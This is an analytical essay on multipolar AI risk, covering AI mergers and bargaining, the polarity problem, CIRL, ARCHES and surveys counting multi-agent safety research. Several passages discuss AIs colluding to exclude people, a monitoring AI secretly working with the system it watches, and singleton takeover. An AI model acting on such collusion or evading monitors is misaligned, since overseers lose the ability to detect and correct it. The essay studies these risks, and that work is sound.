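Even if war between AIs is wasteful, they could avoid it without merging if each defended itself well enough that attacking it wasn't worthwhile. In cybersecurity, attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides spend little, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The advantage may shift towards defenders as both sides spend more and defenders find most of the flaws.

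Larger numbers of AIs also favour defence, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue. An AI that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival and divide its resources between the attacks. If it has an 80% chance of beating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five of five rivals is only about 33%. An AI that isn't sure whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, because another may be preparing to attack it. The result could be a lasting balance among AIs that trade and compete with each other. They could still ruin anything they share, as the two companies' agents did with the fish.

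A merger also has to deal with AIs that arrive later. If the group gave a share to any newcomer strong enough to cause trouble, each member would have a reason to create newcomers with its own goals. If the group refused to share, it would have to fight newcomers or stop people from building them. Consensus-1 avoids the problem by running on most of the world's AI chips and limiting how fast anyone may develop new AI. So a lasting merger would need to control who can build AI, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

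Three or more founding members also face a problem that two do not. Suppose three equally strong AIs divide a prize worth 1, and any two of them can overpower the third. If A and B take half each, C can keep 0.4 and offer A 0.6 to change sides. B, now left with nothing, can then offer C 0.5 and keep 0.5. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by leaving out the third. A binding agreement would stop the cycle, but each AI would want to sign only while it was in the winning pair.

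### Would many AIs be safer for people?

The idea of a merged bloc matters for what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the polarity problem, the question of how likely the future is to contain one dominant superintelligence or several. They think several would probably be safer for people. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. A single dominant AI would then have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, while in a world with very many AIs, about 10% of them would be. People might also gain influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

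If each of 20 AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This assumes the AIs succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if companies use similar training methods, and if all of them share the same flaw, having 20 is no better than having one.

A merger would not necessarily defeat this argument. If two of the 20 AIs were aligned and all 20 had equal bargaining power, human values would get a tenth of the weight in the combined goal. For people who mainly want to survive and live well, a tenth of the universe's resources might be nearly as good as all of them. Yudkowsky accepted similar reasoning in 2013 about one friendly AI in a million. But the aligned AIs would have to be among the founders of the merger and strong enough that the others preferred a deal to a fight.

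AIs that care about people may also bargain badly because they care. In the 2026 story, the two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, yet they get three quarters of space. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and it would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. Its rivals can exploit this, and they are also free to break laws and cause harm without asking anyone's permission.

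Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders, and that having many AIs is safer only if such wars are rare. This is in tension with their view that rival AIs have rational grounds for fighting, but doesn't contradict it, because most of their model concerns a first attack that ends with one winner, not a long war. Still, people would do well only if the AIs could keep the peace among themselves without making a deal that leaves people out. Someone who expects Yudkowsky's merger would say that the skills AIs need to keep the peace would also let them make such a deal.

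### Does a merged bloc make research on many agents less urgent?

The bloc could be dangerous without being a perfect single agent, as long as AIs find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives a reason to expect this. It applies the theory of war used in the polarity paper, which he co-wrote, to conflict between people and AI with broadly human abilities, and argues that failures of information and of commitment would both be especially likely. People have trouble measuring what an AI can do and understanding how it works, and the two sides analyse information differently. Two AIs that could inspect each other would have fewer of these problems.

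If this is right, some research on many agents becomes less valuable, because superintelligences that are good at making deals will need little human help to avoid wars with each other. Some of the work could do harm, because a method that lets AIs prove their commitments to each other would also help them agree to exclude people.

But other work becomes more pressing. In AI 2027, the company has older AIs watch Agent-5, and one of them, Agent-4, is secretly working with it. A company that relies on some AIs to monitor others needs to know when they would collude, and testing each one alone will not reveal that. Which AIs take part in a merger and how strong they are also matter, because they determine the weights, and both are decided beforehand, while people still have some influence. Research on threats could help too. If an AI like Elara-3 had a better answer to blackmail, the people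 it served might get more than a quarter.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about the Foresight Institute's funding interests, proposes including people in these deals through personal AI assistants that seek and negotiate agreements. If the assistants' code were partly open, others could test in advance whether the assistants would keep their promises. The post presents this mainly as a way to make cooperation between people easier. It would also address Yudkowsky's point that humans can't take part because they can't reason about the code, if each assistant is faithful to its owner and can deal with much stronger AIs.

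That condition is the strongest argument for the single-agent focus. If nobody can align any of the AIs, none of them will bargain on behalf of people, and a better theory of bargaining will mostly help the AIs. People therefore need at least one aligned system in almost any version of this future. But this supports working on alignment first only if the merger comes quickly. If AIs compete for years before they can trust a joint successor, people will have to live through that competition, including the commitment races and shifts in power that make agreement difficult, and an aligned AI will need to know how to survive it.

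## Did later alignment research assume one human and one AI?

From about 2016, more of the people working on AI safety came from robotics and machine learning. They were more interested in building machines that learn what people want than in writing down a perfect goal for an ideal superintelligence. But their best-known statements of the problem still involved just one person and one AI system.

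### A robot that learns by watching

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined alignment as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and improves them by watching the human act. It still maximizes expected utility, but its uncertainty about its utility function gives it a reason to learn.

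In one of their examples, Alice makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If Alice were working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she did that here and the robot took it at face value, it would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips. The 92 paperclips would be worth about 47.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she hardly cares which she gets, and it makes 50 of each, for a total worth 51. So Alice does better by teaching the robot than by doing what would be best if she were alone.

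Now suppose Bob shares the robot, and he wants only staples while Alice wants only paperclips. The robot could know both of their wishes perfectly and still not know whether to make 90 of one thing or 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in their discussion of related work that it would be interesting to extend the game to a group of people with competing objectives.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed to solve the game and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but it kept the two players, one human and one robot. Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers and had meanwhile studied a robot with several owners in his work with Critch on Alice and Bob's cake, so the same small group of researchers worked on both the single-human and multi-human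 problems.

### What the user wants

Christiano's 2018 definition of intent alignment also has two parties, an AI and its operator. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned if it believed the person wanted apples. Christiano wanted to separate an AI's motives from its knowledge and ability because he thought bad motives were the most urgent problem.

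In his AXRP interview, Christiano described alignment as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". A few sentences later, he described an aligned system as one "trying to do what we want it to do". The two descriptions mean the same thing if there is only one person. But if a factory owner's AI saves money by dumping waste in a river, it may be doing what its owner wants and the opposite of what the neighbours want. The slip is easy to make, and people speak loosely in interviews, so it is weak evidence about Christiano's own views.

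Some readers objected that if the definition of alignment covers only motives, protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs becomes a matter of competence, which sounds less urgent. Christiano agreed that nobody should settle research priorities by choosing a definition.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) were more explicit about what they left out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asks how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The user judges outcomes, a model learns to predict those judgements, and an agent trains to score well according to the model. When outcomes become too complicated for the user to judge, previously trained agents help. The plan can therefore involve several AI systems, but they all serve the same user.

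Leike and colleagues considered the technical problem of "aligning a single agent to a single user". They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off different users' preferences, "despite their obvious importance". They argued that their method would work for any user and any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. This deliberate division of labour was defensible, since choosing whose intentions an AI should follow achieves little if nobody can make it follow anyone's. They also considered competition, and wanted aligned agents to be as cheap and capable as others so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

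### Four kinds of delegation

David Krueger, one of the people who wrote that proposal, then worked with Critch on a much broader one. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classified the ways people can hand tasks to AI by the number of people, given first, and the number of AI systems. The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind | Example |
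|---|---|
| Single/single | One person uses one AI assistant |
| Single/multi | One company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | A town's residents share one AI that plans their bus routes |
| Multi/multi | Rival companies each use AI agents to set prices |

Critch and Krueger counted an organization as a single human if it was united enough for an AI to treat it as one person, but they left open when that is the case. They preferred the term "delegation" to "alignment" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous with many systems. A group of AIs might count as aligned if each one serves its own owner, or only if their combined effect is good.

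They also did not base their argument on superintelligence or rational agents. They called an AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. Such a technology need not be smarter than people at everything, just as a virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond. It also need not be a single system, since a catastrophe could come from many AIs interacting with each other and with people.

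According to what Critch and Krueger call the multiplicity thesis, a world with one person and one powerful AI would not last long. They described four ways it could end:

1. Outsiders try to own the system or share control of it, because so much depends on it.
2. The people who built it disagree about how to use it. They may never have discussed this beforehand, especially if they did not expect to succeed.
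3. The builders sell copies.
4. Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

Outside pressure and quarrels among the builders increase the number of people involved, and sales and imitation increase the number of AI systems. All four processes seem plausible given what has happened since. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, companies sell access to the same model to huge numbers of customers, and freely downloadable models follow close behind the best ones. A fast local takeoff could prevent imitation, because the first project might stop its rivals, but it would do less to prevent a struggle over who controls that project.

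### What the earlier agendas left out

Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier research agendas and judged that four of them do not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. These four were MIRI's 2014 agenda on aligning superintelligence, its 2016 agenda on advanced machine learning, the 2016 paper on accidents by Amodei and colleagues, and the DeepMind proposal that Krueger had helped write. The fifth, a set of research priorities from 2015 by Russell and others, was a partial exception because its section on law and ethics can be read as dealing with the problem.

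This is useful evidence for the critics and matches what Leike and colleagues said about their own scope. But the review covers only five documents and omits Clifton's agenda on conflict between AIs, which had appeared six months earlier. It also assessed whether the agendas covered many people, which is a different question from whether they covered many AIs.

Critch and Krueger still devoted 12 of their 29 research directions to single/single delegation, which involves one person and one AI, and 4 to cases with many people and many AIs. They thought that if people could not solve the simplest case, they were very unlikely to solve the harder ones.

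One of the four multi/multi directions is to find economic roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. Critch and Krueger gave the example of Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire specialist firms to make their pages rank highly on Google. She hires one to design her layout, then to choose her headlines, and eventually to write all of her posts. Each step makes sense for her, but by the end she is no longer a writer. They suggested using program equilibrium to study such cases, modelling the person as one of the programs and asking whether either player would gain by replacing their own program.

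### Can solving the simple case make things worse?

Research on single/single delegation (one human, one AI) helps people understand the harder cases, but Critch and Krueger argued that applying its results could still do harm. If a breakthrough lets companies release many AI systems, each serving its own customer, a multi/multi world (many humans, many AIs) arrives immediately. Engineers will have tested how each system behaves with its user, but nobody will have worked out how the systems affect each other.

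Critch went further in a post later that year, rating areas of AI research by how much they help to prevent extinction and how neglected they are. He thought progress in alignment would mostly speed up the release of powerful AI, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He gave preference learning, which includes the DeepMind proposal, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He gave research on training many agents together 2 out of 10, because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast machines, and because machines that cooperate well might leave people out.

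His arithmetic shows why he thought aligning each system separately was such a demanding standard. Suppose people hand tasks to AI a million times, and a single failure could cause a catastrophe. If each operation is safe with probability *p*, whatever happens in the others, then all of them are safe with probability *p* multiplied by itself a million times. To be 55% sure that nothing goes wrong, we need

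*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994

Each operation must therefore be 99.99994% safe. If each is only 99.9999% safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 37%.

Harm that builds up gradually gives a similar result. To keep total pollution below 100 units, a million operations must each add less than 0.0001 units on average, an amount that may look far too small to worry about. (Critch wrote 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.)

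The calculation for catastrophes is most worrying if failures are independent. A million copies of one program might instead all be sound or all share a flaw, in which case someone who is 55% sure that the design is sound can be almost 55% sure that every copy is. But conditions change, and Critch asked how anyone could know that an operation would be safe a million times because it had been safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting.

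Robustness research tries to answer questions like this by making AI systems reliable when conditions change. Critch expected this research, too, mostly to speed up the release of AI, and Christiano questioned that. Suppose a company's AI scores 3 for reliability and 3 for speed, and each score rises by 1 point a year. In Critch's view, the company releases its product as soon as reliability reaches a set level. If that level is 6, it releases after three years. If better robustness research makes reliability rise by 2 points a year, it releases after a year and a half, and the product is no more reliable. But if the company waits until the two scores add up to 12, the research brings release forward from three years to two, and reliability at release rises from 6 to 7. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he could treat it as the only factor.

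Companies have released chatbots that they knew would sometimes invent facts, so they seem to trade reliability against other qualities. But Critch correctly forecast that preference learning would take off. Two years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. This confirms that the research was commercially appealing, but it isn't evidence about whether the world would have used the extra time to negotiate treaties.

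Another reader pointed out that alignment research could help with regulation. Critch himself had argued that governments can more easily demand something of companies once researchers have shown it is possible. If nobody knows how to stop AI from doing things that no one wants, companies can call a law against such behavior unreasonable.

### Will aligned assistants sort it out?

Christiano argued in reply to Critch that people with faithful AI assistants could use them to negotiate, draft agreements and understand what is happening to their society. He thought solving the single/single problem would therefore supply much of what people need for the harder ones. Many of the remaining improvements, in his view, were for institutions to make, with little need for computer scientists.

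Critch and Krueger had already set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of this. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They can also point to the engineers who developed the internet's basic protocols and coordinated without any formal hierarchy.

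Pessimists can point to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways that helped send prices plunging. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and poison gas before they had worked out how to fight a war with them. Critch and Krueger asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution or attempts to seize power, before anyone had adapted.

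None of these examples settles the matter. The ozone treaty shows that countries can cooperate against a shared danger, but they had years to do it. The flash crash shows that algorithms can fail together, but also that the damage can be reversible, since share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. Critch and Krueger argued that researchers should prepare technical solutions for the multi/multi world before people urgently need them, and did not try to predict which view would turn out to be right. Someone who leans towards the optimistic view could accept their conclusion.

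Critch gave two reasons for not leaving the problem to the assistants. He did not think making everyone more powerful would automatically make society healthier, since it might intensify their conflicts. He therefore wanted AI systems that other people could inspect and recognize as fair, even if the systems' owners had not asked for this. He also thought people who had not worked on the questions themselves would be unable to tell whether the AI's answers were any good.

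### Whose preferences count?

Critch's favourites included computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions. He gave it 7 out of 10 because he expected people to demand a say in AI systems that affect whole societies. The field addresses the question that Leike and colleagues set aside.

Researchers have found that ordinary training already combines people's conflicting preferences in a particular way. Suppose 100 people rate three possible answers from a chatbot. 55 prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 prefer B to C and C to A. A majority prefers A to each of the alternatives, so A wins 55% of its comparisons. But B wins 45% of its comparisons against A and all of them against C, or 72.5% on average. If a developer pools equal numbers of each comparison and fits a single score to every answer, which is the usual method, B gets the highest score.

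This is how the Borda count, a voting system, works: an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. In 2023 Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues proved that the usual training method implicitly applies this rule when people disagree for reasons the data do not record. B may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer has used a voting rule without deciding to.

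A group that included Conitzer and Russell argued in 2024 that developers should openly choose such rules, the people who give feedback, and the form that feedback takes. Social choice theory can show what each rule does, but it can't supply a perfect one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options always meets a short list of reasonable conditions, unless one person's ranking decides everything.

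Another approach avoids choosing one answer. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralistic alignment. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an AI could lay out the range of reasonable views, answer from whichever point of view the user requests, or give each answer as often as a particular population would. These methods suit conversation much better than action. An AI that helps run a region's water supply can describe every opinion about a proposed dam, but the region must still either build it or not.

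### Ranking the people an AI serves

AI companies rank the people who give instructions, which is simpler than combining everyone's wishes. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, puts the company's own fixed rules first, then the developers who build products on its models, then users. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users, though the order is not strict. An airline can tell Claude to discuss only flights, and a passenger can't overrule this. But the airline may not turn Claude against the passenger, for instance by having it deny being an AI when the passenger sincerely asks.

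These rules do go beyond one human and one AI. They settle many everyday conflicts without a vote or a measure of how strongly the airline and the passenger feel. But they apply mainly to people who give the AI instructions. The companies also tell their models to avoid harming people outside the conversation, but those people have no place in the ranking and no say in how the model weighs their interests.

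Anthropic writes the ranking that puts it at the top. Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. This addresses the danger from insiders that Davidson and colleagues described, but Anthropic trains the model and could change the instruction.

The rules help much less when many owners use many AIs. In Alexander's example of 1,000 fish farms, a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 a month and costs the other farms a total of $999. An AI that merely obeyed its owner would switch the filter off. One that gave full weight to harm to others would keep it on, and if every farm used such an AI, the lake would stay clean. But each farmer could save $300 a month by changing to a supplier whose AI merely obeys its owner.

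## How much research addressed these risks, and how has that changed?

Critch and Krueger's review of five research agendas is suggestive, but five agendas are too few to show what the whole field worked on. Several people have since made larger counts or asked researchers directly. These studies cover different people, years and kinds of risk, so a low figure from one and a higher figure from another don't show a trend.

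### 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) made the broadest count, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, to find out how much AI safety has in common with AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They collected 1,775 ethics papers, the full output of the field's two main conferences since 2018, and 1,780 safety papers, stopping in July 2025. AI safety has no conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. These included MIRI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which study interacting agents, but also Google Research and Meta.

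One of the two then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels from a list of risks. Their safety list has 56 labels, which they used 3,507 times. Sorted by the kinds of risk in this debate, the labels divide as follows:

| Kind of risk | Labels included | Times used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents | Goal conflicts, miscoordination, social dilemmas, collusion | 180 | 5.1% |
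| Classic superintelligence worries | Instrumental goals, self-improvement, resisting shutdown, hidden goals learned in training, tampering with one's own reward | 211 | 6.0% |
| Wrong or gamed objectives | Misspecified goals, reward hacking | 242 | 6.9% |
| Misuse | Jailbreaking, cyberattacks, weapons, coups, deepfakes, removing a model's safeguards | 183 | 5.2% |
| Structural | "Accumulative systemic risks" | 114 | 3.3% |
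| Everything else | Noisy data, poor modelling choices, unfamiliar inputs and so on | 2,577 | 73.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the labels went to ordinary engineering problems, and the most common label, with 282 uses, was for suboptimal modelling choices. Another reader might group a few labels differently, which would change the shares, but no reasonable grouping makes the rogue maximizer the main subject of these papers. Most of the engineering problems concern one model at a time, so critics are right that research on single systems dominates. But most of that research looks like ordinary machine learning and draws little on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

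That conclusion applies to a very wide definition of the field. A few dozen theorists writing in 2010 would hardly show up among 1,780 papers, many from large laboratories, even if they had all thought only about a single superintelligence.

Some papers may have two or three of the 180 multi-agent labels, so the labels may cover fewer than 180 papers. If all the labels are on safety papers, they cover between 66 and 180 papers, or about 4% to 10% of the total. Some of these papers have little to do with the dangers Critch described. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a paper on competition between human and AI creators of online content as a "multi-agent goal conflict".

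Proposed remedies for these risks were rarer than concerns about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a separate list of labels for ways of reducing risk and applied them 3,813 times. Game-theoretic models of AI ecosystems account for 66 of these, learning the preferences of several people or agents for 24, safe Pareto improvements and similar guarantees for 13, and cooperation through inverse reinforcement learning for 8. Together, these four labels make up 2.9% of the total. By comparison, the single label for helping a model cope with unfamiliar inputs was applied 217 times.

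Neither risk list has a label for gradual loss of human influence. The closest labels, all in the ethics list, are job displacement and unemployment (15 uses), deskilling (9) and corporate capture of regulation (75). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh refined their lists while studying the papers, so a risk that hardly anybody wrote about was unlikely to get a label. The lists are therefore a poor way to find risks that researchers neglected completely.

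### Where the figure of six comes from

Of the 15 themes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified in part of their collection, the rarest is "Individual safety does not establish collective safety", which only six papers discuss. This theme covers collusion between AI systems, failures to coordinate, and systems that fail together because they share a component.

The themes come only from papers that seriously address the other field. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. A paper had to score at least 3 on either scale, and 163 papers did (4.6% of those with available text). A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read these papers and derived the themes from them.

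The six papers are 3.7% of the 163, but that share doesn't measure the size of the multi-agent literature. A paper proving a theorem about two programs that read each other's code need not mention AI ethics, so it would fall outside the 163 however important it was. Of the 163, 92 come from the collection's safety papers. If 4% to 10% of those 92 were about many agents, as in the full collection, we would expect roughly three to nine such papers. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but six doesn't look unusually low. The count does show that researchers who connect the two fields seldom do so through multi-agent risk.

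Race incentives, a structural risk, attracted about four times as many papers as the safety of groups of AI systems. About two dozen of the 163 papers discussed how competition undermines safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divided the 163 into three groups, by whether they attack the other field, place its concerns alongside their own, or try to build on both, and between 13.6% and 15.6% of each group discussed the topic. These papers mostly agreed that competition undermines safety, but disagreed about whether companies and states could make promises to cooperate credible.

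To check some of this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing. The later figures are respectable but not fully independent of the model's scores. Nobody else checked the risk labels or the themes in this way.

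### Companies and agendas

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. They found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, and they did not expect the companies' incentives to work on it to grow much stronger. The same was true of two other approaches, building deliberately misaligned models to study and designing systems to be safe from the start.

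Delaney, Guest and Williams defined safe development in terms of large-scale accidents and misuse. A paper about competition between companies would not have qualified, so their count can't show whether the three companies neglected structural risk. They also acknowledged that the companies may have done work they did not publish.

In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked mainly at peer-reviewed safety research and found a lot of practical work on subjects such as interpretability and resistance to adversarial attack. They were arguing against the idea that AI safety is mostly about extinction, but their finding also complicates the critics' account, because the peer-reviewed literature was never mainly about superintelligence.

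Volunteers have published yearly "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety since 2023. These list active research agendas and roughly estimate how many people work on many of them. Those estimates are closer to what critics want to know than a count of papers. The 2025 edition groups agendas that start from many agents under their own heading. That may mean there was more such work, or only that the editors found a better way to organize it.

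### What researchers believed

Surveys of opinion measure how much researchers worry about a risk, which can differ from how much they publish on it. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios were a takeover by a single superintelligence, two drawn from Christiano's account of failure, war, and deliberate misuse.

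Respondents disagreed a lot about which scenarios were most likely, and most were unsure of their own estimates. So by 2021, people in the field did not share one picture of how things would go wrong. The survey came too late to show what they believed in 2010, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, spreading 100 points across five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

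Structural risks came out near the top. These are the mean severity, from 1 to 5, and the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes new precautions, for the five risks that the experts rated most severe:

| Risk | Severity | Catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
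| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts put the probability of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing their own goals, the field's traditional worry, at about 17%, but this risk was not among the top five for severity. They thought pragmatic precautions would cut the probability of catastrophe to 7% for competitive dynamics and 11% for power centralization. If they are right, races are dangerous but unusually responsive to ordinary policy, a more hopeful view than Critch's.

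Multi-agent risks were not among the five rated most severe. All the experts also chose their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks, and multi-agent risks were not among the five chosen most often. Yet 109 experts, or 40%, claimed expertise in these risks, more than in weapons and cyberattacks (84) or competitive dynamics (68) and not far behind AI pursuing its own goals (125). By late 2025, many people considered themselves knowledgeable about interacting AI systems. Few of them can have worked on the subject full time, since the study required experience with AI risk in general and let participants name their own specialities.

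The study's categories may also have understated the critics' concern by dividing it among several risks. The production web involves competition between companies, interaction between AI systems and loss of human control, which the study lists separately. The five-year horizon also puts slow risks at a disadvantage, and the researchers acknowledged that their severity scale may suit security disasters better than gradual social change.

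The sample is skewed. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than most experts do, and 79% of respondents whose region was recorded came from North America or Europe. Only nine worked at leading AI companies.

### Neglected by whom?

None of these counts gives yearly figures for multi-agent or structural work before 2018, when the neglect is supposed to have been worst. For those years there is little beyond the three names in "Utopia in the Fog" and the neglect scores that Critch gave ten research areas in his 2020 post, for 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Here are five of them, with 10 as the most neglected:

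| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch, a leading critic of the field's focus on single agents, considered agent foundations much more neglected than multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems by trial and error in a shared environment. This is odd if critics are right that the field studied idealized single agents and ignored groups.

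This is because he was rating the attention of researchers everywhere, not just those in the safety community. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, which had only a small team. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 40 people in the world worked on agent foundations and 1,000 on multi-agent learning, and that a safety community of 50 contributed 20 people to the first and 2 to the second. Computer science as a whole would be neglecting agent foundations, while the safety community would be neglecting multi-agent learning. People who quote only one of these facts can easily misunderstand each other.

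The 998 other people working on multi-agent learning in this example would not fill the gap the critics care about either. Critch expected companies to use this research for their fleets of machines, and he doubted that the field would become more civic-minded on its own. Defenders who say that outsiders had the subject covered need to show that those outsiders studied the dangers of multi-agent systems, not only how to build them.

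Critch's scores also mix the size of an area with how much he thought it mattered. He wrote that he would have given human-robot interaction lower neglect scores had he considered only its size, but that he wanted nearly everyone in AI to move into it. His table also files agent foundations under situations with a single AI, although that area includes the theorems about cooperation between programs. Counting work by his categories would therefore misclassify FairBot as single-AI research.

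### Is there a trend?

All ten of Critch's neglect scores fell between 2015 and 2020. Preference learning, which usually concerns one person and one AI, fell from 5 to 1, while accountability, the only area he associated with many people and many AIs, fell only from 8 to 7. The scores fit the complaint that research on the simplest case grew fastest, but they are one critic's impressions and come from the same post as the complaint.

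The amount of work on many agents has almost certainly grown, because nearly everything in AI safety has, but whether its share has grown is unknown. If a field went from 50 papers a year to 1,000, and its multi-agent papers from 5 to 50, the subject might become much more visible even though its share had halved from 10% to 5%. A snapshot of papers up to 2025, a count from three companies and a survey of opinions can't show whether the share rose or fell.

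Paper counts also leave out a lot of work. Critch's production web and Christiano's account of failure, two of the most discussed descriptions of these risks, were forum posts, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that their collection may miss what people write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, since the Delphi study, with 188 authors, counts the same as a theorem that one person proved in a month. They don't measure spending either, since an experiment with large models can cost far more than years of theory.

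A better count would start with a list of the people and organizations that considered themselves part of AI safety in each year from about 2005, so that later fame did not decide who belonged. It would include their forum posts as well as their papers, and weight each piece by the time spent on it, where that could be estimated. Two or more readers would code every piece without knowing its date, using categories written down in advance. They would record how many AI systems and how many people with conflicting aims it considered, and whether the harm came from misalignment, misuse, interaction or social structure. The same readers would code a sample from general machine learning, economics and political science, to show whether only the safety community neglected these risks or other fields did too.

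To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 10% between two periods, a study would need about 430 pieces from each. Recent years easily supply that many. The early field was small enough that readers could classify everything it produced, and the remaining uncertainty would come from disagreements over classification. If the share stayed far below that of the outside fields until 2017 and then climbed, that would confirm the critics' account of neglect. If the shares were similar all along, the complaint would apply to AI research in general, and the maximizer model could hardly be to blame.

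## Why did so few technical researchers work on structural risks?

Researchers can understand a risk and still not work on it. They may see no way to make progress, believe that others are handling it, think they can do more good elsewhere, or be unable to get funding. A researcher could have any of these reasons without mistakenly picturing AI as a single maximizer.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state such reasons unusually clearly in a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They describe how they hope to stop AI from seriously harming humanity, and sort the risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In a mistake, unlike misalignment, the AI doesn't realize that it is causing harm. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and correcting just one person or system would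 not prevent the harm. Their examples include surveillance that makes dictatorships permanent and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues described.

They then left out both mistakes and structural risks. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. They described structural risks as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and as much harder for an AI developer to address. The remedies often require new norms or institutions, and people may first have to settle politically what counts as a solution. They thought a single technical solution to all or most of these problems was unlikely, and left them for future work.

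Dafoe, one of the co-authors, had helped define structural risk six years earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain this. The picture of a superintelligent maximizer doesn't explain it either, because Shah and colleagues planned for AI about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks and set aside new risks from superintelligence. They also assumed that ability would not jump suddenly without a matching increase in computing power and research effort.

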